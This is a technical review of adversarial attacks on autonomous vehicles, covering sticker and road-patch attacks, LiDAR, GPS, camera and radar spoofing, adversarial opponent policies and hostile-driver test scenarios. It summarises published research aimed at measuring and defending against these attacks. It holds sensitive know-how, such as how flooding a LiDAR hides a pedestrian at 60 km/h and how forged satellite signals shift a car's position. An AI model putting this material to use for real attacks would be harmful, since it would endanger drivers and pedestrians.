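Attacking a car is still very different from attacking a robot arm. When the pattern was trained in simulation, the arm started between 25 and 80 centimetres from the object. An object would have to be 7.5 metres tall to look as large from 30 metres as a 20-centimetre object does from 80 centimetres. The arm also moves slowly among a few objects on a table, without the lane markings or other traffic that could help a car recover.

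### Tests on production cars

The best evidence on production cars concerns traffic signs. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, and reported that printed signs fooled it consistently in real driving, even though the researchers had no access to the system's internals. However, this result covers only one system and is weak evidence about others.

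Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They don't reveal which four. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide the signs from the cars, using three published methods and two public detectors as surrogates. They counted an attack as successful if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

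Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and surrogate model, three times each. Two combinations succeeded every time, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other models. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the methods because none had public code. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the surrogates, so poor rebuilding is unlikely to explain the failures.

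The researchers' explanation is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Stickers meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore have to work the whole time the car could detect it, while a fake sign needs to work only once.

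Wang and colleagues drove towards the sign at 5 mph, or 2.2 metres per second, from about 50 metres away, so the approach took about 22 seconds. If the stickers had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the others, the chance of hiding it throughout would be 0.9²², or about 10%. At 15 metres per second, the approach would take about 3 seconds and the chance would be about 73%. The slow tests, which the researchers chose for safety, may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be at normal speed. The size of this effect is unknown, because successive seconds aren't really independent and faster driving may bring blur and other problems for the attacker.

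Memory can't explain all the failures either. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the only car that any attack fooled has memory. Many of the other failures probably happened because attacks designed on public detectors transfer poorly to the cars' secret ones. But Wang and colleagues calculated that memory would reduce the success of some attacks from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even if the attacker knew the detector's weights.

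These tests did not involve a driving policy, since the cars only had to display a sign, but memory should have a similar effect on driving policies. Kendall and colleagues' Renault acted on one image at a time, so a sign would have stopped affecting it as soon as the sign was hidden. A policy with 30 seconds of history, like Tesla's, could learn to take the hidden sign into account. That history might also make a false object more effective, because a single convincing view could influence the car for longer.

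For steering, the strongest claims come from *Dirty Road Can Attack*, which used patches resembling dirt on the road to attack a production lane-centring system in 80 scenarios taken from recordings of real driving. It reports a 100% collision rate in its safety tests, including with automatic emergency braking. These tests ran the actual driving software in a simulated world and also injected a recorded attack into a real vehicle. The injection shows how the vehicle responds once the attack has produced a wrong output, but not whether a patch on a public road would produce that output.

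These results may differ from the traffic-sign results partly because the attackers knew different things about their targets. Wang and colleagues attacked systems whose models were secret, so they used surrogate models. *Dirty Road Can Attack* optimised its patches directly on lane-detection models, which requires a copy of the model. It also describes the attack as working across model designs.

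### Light, dirt and weather

Placing an object takes minutes, but the object then has to work for hours or days. Lee and colleagues tested an object on the real robot under different lighting. It drew the arm away in 47% to 57% of trials in steady dim or bright light, but in only 33% to 37% when a monitor cast changing light on the scene. A car that drives past trees or under a bridge sees a roadside pattern in similarly changing light.

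The traffic-sign tests covered far less variation. Wang and colleagues tested on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, in 25,000 to 30,000 lux. A street-lit road at night gets around 10 lux, so cameras use longer exposures and lose detail. Boloor and colleagues included rain and sunset, but in a simulator from the late 2010s. Rain makes real asphalt darker and more reflective, so black lines on it could become almost invisible or, if the paint is glossy, much brighter than the road.

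Dirt probably damages fine patterns more than coarse ones. Lee and colleagues roughly approximated its effect by hiding 40% to 70% of their object behind other things. The object still drew the arm away in 43% of trials in the first setting and 37% in the second. A pattern can therefore lose half of its surface and remain dangerous, at least at close range. Patches that already look like dirt may also attract less attention as they get dirtier, although tyres would wear them down.

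How much these conditions protect a car depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to crash a particular car on a particular evening needs the pattern to work in that evening's conditions, while one who doesn't care which car crashes can wait for a dry day with even light and needs only one failure among the hundreds of cars that pass. A pattern that works on 1% of approaches would almost always fail against a chosen car, but over 200 independent approaches by vulnerable cars it has an 87% chance of working at least once. People could report the pattern or paint over it before then.

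Plain objects avoid most of these difficulties, because a cardboard box is an obstacle in any light. Suppose that a planner keeps at least 1 metre away from anything beside its path, and a box reaches 0.8 metres into a 3.6-metre lane. A car 1.9 metres wide then needs 2.9 metres but has only 2.8, so it has to cross the line or stop, even though its software has made no mistake. Protesters have stopped robotaxis with traffic cones. An attacker has little control over the result, however, and the car will most likely stop in front of the box until a passer-by moves it.

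## Deceiving sensors from outside the car

In a spoofing attack, the attacker sends light or radio waves into one of the car's sensors, which registers them as a genuine measurement. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that the attacker uses the sensor's own physical channel and doesn't tamper with the sensor or its digital output. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the car's computers. Spoofing also leaves no object on the road, and the attacker can switch the signal on for one car and off for the next, which isn't possible with paint.

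*Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes spoofing, which makes a sensor's information false, from jamming, which makes the sensor less usable or useless. A car can slow down if jamming leaves its satellite receiver without a position, but it may act on the wrong position if the receiver is spoofed. The distinction is less clear for LiDAR, because some attacks flood the sensor with so many pulses that real objects disappear among random points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) lists this method under spoofing but also calls it jamming. The sensor keeps delivering data during such an attack, so software that doesn't check for unusual noise may treat the road as empty.

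### How a false pulse changes a LiDAR reading

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse in a known direction and measures the time t until the echo returns. The distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light. Thousands of these measurements in different directions form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. An echo from 20 metres away takes about 133 nanoseconds. If a false pulse reaches the sensor 6.7 nanoseconds before the real echo and the sensor accepts it, the object appears 1 metre closer.

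The attacker can change the measured distance but not the direction, which the LiDAR takes from its own scanning. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, describe a spoofed point in this way:

x′ = x + δ · x/‖x‖

Here x is the position where the attacker wants a false point to appear, measured from the sensor, x/‖x‖ is the direction of the laser beam, and δ is the error in distance. To draw a fake car, the attacker needs a small δ for every beam that would hit it. This means synchronising with the LiDAR by predicting when it will fire each pulse and timing the false pulses to match.

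In the first demonstration, in 2015, researchers only replayed the LiDAR's own pulses, so the fake points always appeared farther away than the attacker's equipment. By 2020 researchers could place about 200 points at chosen distances, but a real car close ahead produces about 2,000, so attackers had to look for smaller patterns that an object detector would still mistake for a car. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees of the view of a Velodyne VLP-16, a LiDAR from 2016. That is enough to imitate the whole visible surface of a car without exploiting a weakness in the detector.

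Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern moved back and forth by about 35 centimetres between scans.

### What newer LiDARs prevent

Nearly all earlier experiments had used the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine LiDARs and found that the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could place a chosen pattern. The table gives their point counts for five of the sensors.

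| LiDAR (year) | Relevant feature | Points injected | Points removed | Chosen pattern possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | 5,358 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (2017) | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 | No |
| Livox Horizon (2020) | Random timing | 19,182 | About 19,200 | No |
| Robosense Helios (2021) | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 | No |
| Hesai XT32 (2020) | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | 113 | No |

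The VLP-32c fires pulses in pairs, and the attacker's beam is too wide to spoof each pulse separately, so false points also come in pairs at equal distances. Random timing varies when the sensor fires, which makes it practically impossible for an attacker to synchronise with it. It scatters false points with a standard deviation of 26 metres on the Horizon and 1.5 metres on the Helios. With a pulse fingerprint, the sensor accepts only echoes with the right spacing between pulses. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

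A sixth sensor, the Ouster OS1-32, registered only 28 false points because the researchers had no laser of the right wavelength, so the low number is not evidence that the sensor would resist better-equipped attackers.

To test whether scattered points still look like a car, the researchers applied the measured errors to recorded road data and ran five object detectors on the result. The detectors reported the fake car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but the averages fell to between 16% and 34% with it.

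The training data mattered even more than the design of the detector. One design still reported the fake car in every case after training on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, but in only 16% of cases on average after training on Waymo's public data. The version trained on nuScenes also recognised a car from as few as ten points. A detector this sensitive is easy to fool with fake cars, but it should be harder to stop it from detecting real ones. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. An attacker who doesn't know how a company trained its detector can't easily predict which attack will work better.

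The fingerprint reduced the success of attacks that hide objects by 63%, but reduced the success of attacks that add fake cars by only 3% on average. About 100 points that get past the check can be enough to create a fake car, while removing 100 points from a real car that reflects thousands leaves most of it visible.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

An attacker who wants to hide an object doesn't need to place points precisely. If false pulses arrive much more often than the LiDAR fires, every measurement within reach of the attacker's beam picks up one at a random moment, and the points that belonged to the object scatter. This works without synchronisation, so randomising the LiDAR's firing times gives much less protection than it does against attacks that need synchronisation. In an outdoor test by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, the detector used in Apollo, Baidu's open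 driving software, missed five cars in front of the sensor for more than ten seconds. The attack equipment was at most 10 metres from the sensor.

Some of the same researchers later attacked a LiDAR on a fast-moving car. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used roadside equipment that finds a LiDAR and keeps aiming at it. Earlier tests on moving targets had reached at most 5 km/h and a range of 15 metres. In the new test, a car with a LiDAR on its roof drove along a private road at up to 60 km/h, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood 2 metres beside the lane and 10 metres in front of the equipment. A person drove the car, so the test measured only what an object detector reported.

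The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The figures without an attack are 100% minus the detection rates in the study.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
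| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that the method works at driving speed. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h. If the software also needs half a second to react, the car travels another 8 metres, so the software must recognise the pedestrian at least 28 metres away. The attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously from 70 metres to 28 metres, for about 2.5 seconds. Detections in the last 20 metres would come too late to prevent a collision with someone standing in the lane.

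The AT128 has a pulse fingerprint, and the researchers developed a second method for it that uses partial knowledge of the sensor's scan timing. In a stationary test, the older method removed at most about 20% of the points from the AT128 and the XT32, while the new one removed 100% from the AT128 and 96% from the XT32. On the moving car, the new method clearly worked beyond 40 metres. But between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% success rate there shows no effect. In the last 10 metres it missed the pedestrian less often under attack, which the attack is very unlikely to have caused. The short-range figures for this sensor come from four runs at each speed and are probably unreliable.

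The researchers also projected a fake wall into a VLP-32c's data at 60 km/h. The wall had about 1,000 points on average when it was 20 to 30 metres ahead. The sensor's paired pulses matter little for this shape because the points on a flat wall straight ahead are at nearly the same distance.

Driving software controlled the vehicle only in the low-speed tests. A small electric vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR ran Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, at 5 km/h towards an inflatable model of an SUV. It stopped 7 metres short without the attack but drove into the model when attacked. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a fake wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The two tests show that false light signals can make the vehicle move or stop wrongly. However, the sensor dates from 2017, and the software found obstacles by grouping neighbouring LiDAR points. The collision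 also happened at only 5 km/h, and none of these experiments showed a spoofed self-driving car crashing at 60 km/h.

### Aim, line of sight and other limits

At 100 metres, an aiming error of 0.1 degrees moves the beam by 17 centimetres, which may be enough to miss the sensor. The equipment in the 2025 study follows a car only from side to side. It is designed for a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height, and a passing lorry would block the beam.

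The attack also affects only part of the car's view. For the AT128 and XT32, the researchers aimed to clear a horizontal angle of 20 degrees. That area is about 10.6 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres, but only 3.5 metres wide at 10 metres. Someone who steps into the road from the other side may remain visible.

Flooding a LiDAR with pulses produces an unusual pattern of noise, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect software to be able to recognise it and slow the car down. The team's later paper, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), covers both the attacks and their detection. Recovering the hidden object is harder than detecting the attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* argues that the points no longer contain enough information to recover it, and instead uses the complete light signal that the sensor receives before it computes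 any points.

In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri call the industry's practices against GPS, radar and LiDAR attacks relatively mature. This looks too optimistic for LiDAR, because in tests on two mass-produced sensors, the AT128 and XT32, the sensors' fingerprints did not stop the newer method. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to an attack on a public road, though they call their equipment costly and acknowledge that robotaxis may have their own protections. They informed companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars before publishing.

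Some attacks avoid these limits by not using a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic interference with a LiDAR's internal parts, including the receiver and the mechanism that steers the beam. This doesn't quite fit the definition of spoofing, because radio waves disturb a sensor that measures light. Another attack uses a mirror, which needs no power. The mirror reflects the LiDAR's beam onto another object, and the sensor reports that object along the beam's original direction. This can make an object appear where there is none, or hide the surface that the beam should have hit. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that mirrors caused hazardous driving in Autoware, and tests different arrangements in the CARLA simulator. A mirror doesn't have to follow the car, but like any placed object it works only from certain positions.

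### Giving the car a wrong position

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR to locate themselves. In a process called scan matching, the software compares the current scan with a map and looks for the position where the two fit best. False points can make a wrong position fit better than the true one. If the software then calculates that the car is half a metre too far to the right, it steers half a metre to the left, even though every other module works correctly.

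*SLAMSpoof* (2025) notes that a car usually has less than 1 metre between its side and the lane markings, so a small position error can take it out of its lane. The researchers spoofed the position of a LiDAR-equipped robot during a long drive and made it leave its planned path under each of three localisation algorithms. Such attacks often fail where the surroundings have many distinctive features, because the software can still find the right position from the genuine points. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues changed the false points over time, which they report made the attack much more effective in cities and indoors. They also propose a defence that compares the LiDAR position with the car's motion sensors. If the LiDAR position drifts sideways while the motion sensors register no sideways movement, the software can reject it.

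An attacker can also shift a car's calculated position by forging satellite positioning signals. A receiver calculates its distance from several satellites using the arrival times of their signals, and a timing error of 1 nanosecond changes the distance by about 30 centimetres. The real signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, that the forged signals have to match the real ones in frequency, phase and timing. In what they call a carry-off attack, the forged signals first agree with the real ones, then gradually take over and move the calculated position away from the true one.

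*Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) describes GPS spoofing as more mature than other kinds. But deceiving a receiver is easier than moving a self-driving car out of its lane. Zhang and colleagues say the spoofing is often precise only to about a metre, which is more than the 0.85 metres of free space on each side of the car in the earlier lane example. Modern cars also combine the satellite position with data from motion sensors, cameras or LiDAR. If the software ignores any drift faster than 10 centimetres per second, the attacker needs 8.5 seconds to shift the position by 0.85 metres. A car at 15 metres per second travels 128 metres in that time, so the transmitter would have to follow it or have a long range. If a car uses cameras to stay in its lane, a larger GPS error may still send it down the wrong street but shouldn't make it drive off the road.

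### Cameras and radar

An attacker can project a false sign, lane line or pedestrian onto a real surface, and the camera records it like anything else in the scene. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an early experiment in which projected traffic signs passed for real ones. Projection is similar to placing an object in the scene, but the attacker can change the image or show it only briefly. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that projects images in short bursts to avoid anomaly checks.

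Daylight severely limits projectors. A 3,000-lumen projector lighting 10 square metres adds 300 lux. That is about 1% of the light during the sunny afternoon traffic-sign tests described earlier, but 30 times the light on a street-lit road at night. The projected image also has to stay where the moving car's camera captures it at the right size and angle.

Attackers can shine lasers or infrared lamps straight into the camera. According to Zhang and colleagues, lasers can make a car misread traffic lights and infrared light can create false detections, but a moving lens is hard to aim at. Sound can also blur the picture, because vibrations at the right pitch disturb the camera's image stabiliser. The sound source must be close and well aligned, and the result depends on how the manufacturer mounted the sensor.

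A car's radar sends out radio waves whose frequency changes in a regular pattern, and calculates an object's distance and speed from the delay and frequency of the echo. A spoofer that imitates the pattern can create a false vehicle or make a real one appear to move, and a strong enough signal can drown out real echoes. The attacker has to learn or estimate the pattern, which some manufacturers make harder by varying it at random. The false signal also weakens with distance, but less than a genuine echo does. Doubling the distance to a small object reduces its echo to a sixteenth, because the radar's signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, while doubling the distance to a spoofer reduces its signal to a quarter.

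Zhang and colleagues assess these attacks mainly by how precisely the attacker controls the error and how many consecutive readings it affects. Precise control and sustained errors are both hard to achieve against a moving car. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their survey had been tested with several sensors combined, so tests of the other 55 don't show what a car would do when its camera and radar disagree.

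### Why a spoofed scan is not a computed perturbation

Attacks on RL policies usually give the attacker exact control over the policy's inputs. In SUMO experiments by Fan and colleagues, the attacker could change any of the 26 numbers describing the car and its six nearest neighbours. Spoofing sensors gives a different kind of control, as two of the LiDAR attacks show.

| | Computed change in SUMO | Fake object on a VLP-16 | Hidden object on a newer LiDAR |
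|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Any of the 26 numbers | Distances of points within the beam | Distances of points within the beam |
| Size | At most 0.05 per number in one study | Up to the sensor's range | The object disappears |
| Precision | Exact | About 10 cm per point, 35 cm per scan | Random |
| What the attacker must know | Every observation and the intended action | When the sensor fires | Sensor location, and for some models part of the scan timing |

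The measured errors look small compared with the changes assumed in SUMO. With the scaling in the earlier example, the permitted change of 0.05 is 10 metres, while an error of 35 centimetres is only 0.00175. An attacker targeting a VLP-16 might therefore control the reported distance of a ghost vehicle quite accurately.

Speed is much harder to control. Suppose the perception software estimates speed from two scans a tenth of a second apart, each with an independent position error of 35 centimetres. The typical speed error is then 0.35 × √2 / 0.1, or about 5 metres per second. Averaging over more scans reduces the error, but the attacker has to keep the ghost moving consistently for longer. The attacker also can't move a real vehicle sideways in the data, because points move only along the beam. To make the vehicle appear in a different direction, the attacker would have to hide it and draw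 another one elsewhere.

Hiding a vehicle, however, can change the policy's input far more than the RL experiments allow. If the list is sorted by distance and the nearest car disappears, the next five each move up one place and the seventh nearest takes the last place. Up to 24 of the 26 numbers change at once, some by much more than the experiments' limit of 0.05. A policy that withstands every change below that limit may still drive into a car that is missing from its input.

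For a policy that reads the LiDAR directly, the comparison depends on how well the attacker controls each point. Suppose the 10,000 inputs in the earlier steering example are LiDAR distances, scaled so that 1 stands for 100 metres, and every weight has magnitude 0.001. Changing every distance by 1 metre in the harmful direction moves the steering by 0.1. A spoofer that covers 20 of 360 degrees reaches about 556 of the distances. Changing these by 1 metre would move the steering by only 0.006, but changing them by 20 metres would move it by 0.11. If the 20-metre changes are in random directions, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.005. Random timing in the sensor therefore removes most of the advantage of gradient-based planning in this example. A cloud of random points may also affect a real network in ways that this calculation can't predict.

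Shining light at a camera makes pixels brighter, but roughly half of the pixels in a computed perturbation have to become darker. Very bright light can darken the rest of the picture if the camera shortens its exposure, but an attacker can't darken individual pixels this way.

For these reasons, high collision rates from exact changes in a simulator don't show that a spoofer could cause the same collisions. A successful spoofing test also doesn't show that an RL policy has the weakness that gradient attacks exploit. In the removal test with Autoware.ai, for example, the planner had no information about the obstacle, and driving on would have been reasonable if the road had been empty.

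### What the tests imply for RL drivers

A person drove the car in the LiDAR tests at 60 km/h, and Autoware.ai drove in the closed-loop tests. *SLAMSpoof* attacked localisation algorithms. None of these experiments fed spoofed sensor data into an RL driving policy, so how far their results apply to such a policy depends on where it sits in the car's driving system.

An RL planner that receives a list of objects from a separate perception system would probably fail as Autoware.ai did if the list came from LiDAR alone. The attack removes the object before the list reaches the planner, so a different training algorithm wouldn't restore it. A planner that stores earlier object positions could do better if the object was visible before the attack began.

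The response to a fake obstacle is harder to predict. Autoware.ai stopped for one. The planner by Lu and colleagues lost reward for coming within a metre of another vehicle, so it would presumably avoid a fake obstacle too, but it might brake or swerve, and swerving could be worse. Zhang and colleagues describe another possible attack on modular cars, in which a fake obstacle at medium distance moves so that the prediction module predicts it will cross the car's path. This could cause hard braking without the attacker having to place points close to the car, which is difficult on modern sensors. An RL planner that takes other vehicles' speeds as input might respond similarly.

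The effect of LiDAR spoofing on an end-to-end policy is the least certain, because a policy trained on clean simulated LiDAR has never encountered thousands of random points. Spoofing has no effect on policies that don't use LiDAR, such as those in Kendall's Renault and Tesla's cars. The LiDAR results are more relevant to Waymo's cars, which do use it, but Waymo's sensors and protections differ from those in the tests.

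Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty in a simulator. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured the errors precisely enough to reproduce them there, so researchers could test an RL policy on missing objects and scattered points instead of exact changes to its inputs. This would show how the policy responds to realistic false data, but not whether an attacker could keep a beam on the car for long enough.

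## Hostile vehicles and false messages

When a hostile driver swerves in front of a self-driving car, the car's sensors measure the swerve correctly and the policy has to respond to it. The driver needs a vehicle but no special equipment and no access to the car's software. But a crash caused this way may reveal little about the policy, because some manoeuvres would cause a crash whoever was driving.

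### An opponent that wins by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that an opponent can defeat an RL policy just by moving strangely in front of it. They attacked simulated robots that had learned competitive games through 680 million to 1,360 million time steps of self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.

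The attacker controls the blocker and can play against the runner as often as necessary, but can't see its weights. Since the runner's policy no longer changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, aᵥ), with aᵥ drawn from the victim's policy

T gives the next state from the current state s and both players' actions. In T′ only the attacker's action a is left to choose, so training the attacker is an ordinary RL problem. Gleave and colleagues solved it with PPO, rewarding the attacker only for winning. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores.

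The trained blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent, and never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Seeing the blocker caused the runner's defeats. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, whereas hiding a normal opponent's position made it lose more often (78% instead of 47%).

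Unfamiliar behaviour alone was rarely enough to win. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these games, although they did much better in a penalty shoot-out. Drivers trained by self-play, such as Gigaflow, may likewise cope with most odd driving but still fail against movements optimised to defeat them.

An attacker controlling a car also has fewer ways to influence what its victim observes than one controlling a humanoid body. In a sumo game, adversaries did far worse with four-legged robots, whose joint positions make up 15 numbers, than with humanoids, which have 24. Fan and colleagues attacked SUMO drivers that received only four numbers about each neighbouring vehicle. The comparison is rough, since four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

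Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one originally had, this time by tripping the runner.

Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because driving is partly cooperative and even the best possible driving policy may be exploitable. A car that never relied on others to stay in their lanes could hardly overtake. A hostile driver can exploit that reliance even if the policy has no mistakes.

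### Rewarding a driver for someone else's crash

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar method to a simulated four-lane highway. Their victim, trained with PPO among rule-based cars, receives the positions and speeds of five vehicles. At each step it changes lane to the left or right, speeds up, slows down or carries on. The researchers then trained a hostile driver with TD3 against the finished policy, using these rewards:

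| Outcome | Hostile driver's reward |
|---|---|
| Only the victim crashes | 1 |
| Both crash | 0.5 |
| Neither crashes | 0 |
| Only the hostile driver crashes | −1 |

The 0.5-point reward for a shared crash can make ramming the better strategy. Suppose a subtle manoeuvre makes the victim crash alone in 40% of attempts and otherwise has no effect, while ramming works in 90%. The attacker then averages 0.4 points with the manoeuvre and 0.45 by ramming. If the attacker instead lost 1 point for a shared crash, as a person in the car might, ramming would average −0.9.

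Srinivasan and colleagues write that the victim collided in many cases, but they report the damage as a drop in its reward and give no collision rate. The reward also counted speed, so part of the drop may reflect slower driving. A victim retrained against the hostile driver earned more reward and lasted longer over 100 runs.

In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), attackers with limited acceleration and steering caused accidents in 208 of 630 simulated sequences (33%). The victim used the intelligent driver model instead of an RL policy. This model is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the distance and speed of the car ahead. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) illustrated four encounters, in traffic based on Waymo's recordings, in which an ordinary RL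 driver often came close to colliding with adversarial vehicles. These four cases were chosen as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### A cut-in at 20 metres per second

Suppose a hostile car moves into the victim's lane and immediately brakes as hard as it can. Both cars are travelling at speed v, the victim starts to brake after a reaction time t, and the front and rear cars brake at a₁ and a₂. To avoid a collision by braking alone, the victim needs a gap of at least

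d = vt + v²/(2a₂) − v²/(2a₁)

If both cars brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, d is 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres. If the hostile car cuts in 5 metres ahead and brakes, no policy with that reaction time can avoid a collision by braking, however well trained. If the hostile car brakes harder than the victim, at 8 m/s² compared with 7 m/s², the distance the victim needs rises to 13.6 metres.

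A crash of this kind may be fairly mild. If the cars start 5 metres apart and both brake at 7 m/s², they touch after about 1.7 seconds. The victim is then only 3.5 metres per second (13 km/h) faster than the car in front, because it has been braking equally hard for most of that time. The danger may be greater for the vehicles behind.

The 10-metre limit assumes that the victim does nothing until the other car is in its lane and braking. But a lane change takes a few seconds, and a good driver responds to its first signs. If the victim slows at 2 m/s² for one second before the other car brakes, it will be travelling 2 metres per second slower and the gap will be a metre longer. The victim then needs a gap of only 3.6 metres instead of 10, so responding a second earlier may prevent a collision that would be unavoidable once the other car brakes.

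A policy that crashes after a car cuts in 25 metres ahead clearly has a fault, since it had two and a half times the distance it needed. Between these extremes, whether the policy is to blame depends on how early a driver should notice the threat and how quickly they should react, and on whether there was room to steer away.

### Deciding which crashes were avoidable

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collision tests, counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres. At a speed v of 20 metres per second, that threshold is 32.3 metres.

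This rule ignores reaction time and is too generous to the attacker in a sudden cut-in. In the example with a 5-metre gap, the collision came 1.7 seconds after the hostile car entered the lane. The lane was therefore still empty two seconds before the collision, and the rule could classify the crash as avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* calls the measure weak evidence of a correctable fault.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the victim's reaction time into the scenario. The program first computes an attack on a victim car that doesn't respond, and fixes the attacker's path. It then looks for a response that begins only after the attack has become visible and a delay has passed. In a cut-in based on traffic from a US highway, the victim keeps to its original course until then and stays safe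 by braking at 2.8 m/s². If the program optimises both cars together instead, the attacker may change its path to follow the victim's response, or the requirement to keep the victim safe may move the attacker away and prevent the attack.

Learned planners failed more often in the resulting scenarios than in the original traffic. Training one planner on the scenarios reduced its failures in critical situations. How much it improved depended on how many seconds of following distance the example responses kept. This fits the cut-in calculation, where a longer gap protects the car whatever the attacker intends.

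Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use the strictest test among these studies. Their standard is the careful and competent driver with whom UN Regulation 157 compares automated lane-keeping systems. After a simulated crash, they replay the hostile car's exact movements and replace the victim with a model of that driver. If the model avoids the crash, they attribute the original crash to the victim's policy.

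The hostile driver, called CARS, was trained on recorded traffic and then refined with PPO. The table compares it with three other methods of generating hostile traffic. The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the hostile car exceeded a physical limit, such as 7 m/s² of braking or acceleration.

| Source of the hostile driving | Crashes a careful driver would have avoided | Time steps beyond physical limits |
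|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

For each of the three older methods, more than half of the crashes it caused would have happened to the careful driver too. Counting every crash as a failure would greatly overstate the policy's weakness. The percentages are shares of crashes, so they don't measure how often each method caused one. The methods were tested on diffusion planners instead of RL policies. Diffusion planners learn to generate likely movements from recorded driving.

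Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on the model of the careful driver. Two alternative models would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the CARS crashes. All three models avoided 73.8% of the crashes, none avoided 2.2%, and their results differed for the other 24%. In German roundabouts, the main model avoided only 57.5% of crashes, probably in part because the modeled driver can brake but not steer away.

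Replaying the hostile car's movements also makes the careful driver's task easier. A person trying to cause a crash would adjust if the victim braked early, but the recorded car does not. Some crashes counted as avoidable in the replay might therefore still have happened with a live attacker.

### From a simulated adversary to a person at the wheel

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) notes that adversaries trained only to cause collisions may spin in place or make turns no car could make. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) describes unrestrained adversaries that hit other cars from behind at extreme speed, or even rear to rear. The paper's own adversary used a 35% narrower range of acceleration and a 51% narrower range of steering, and all its collisions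 looked natural.

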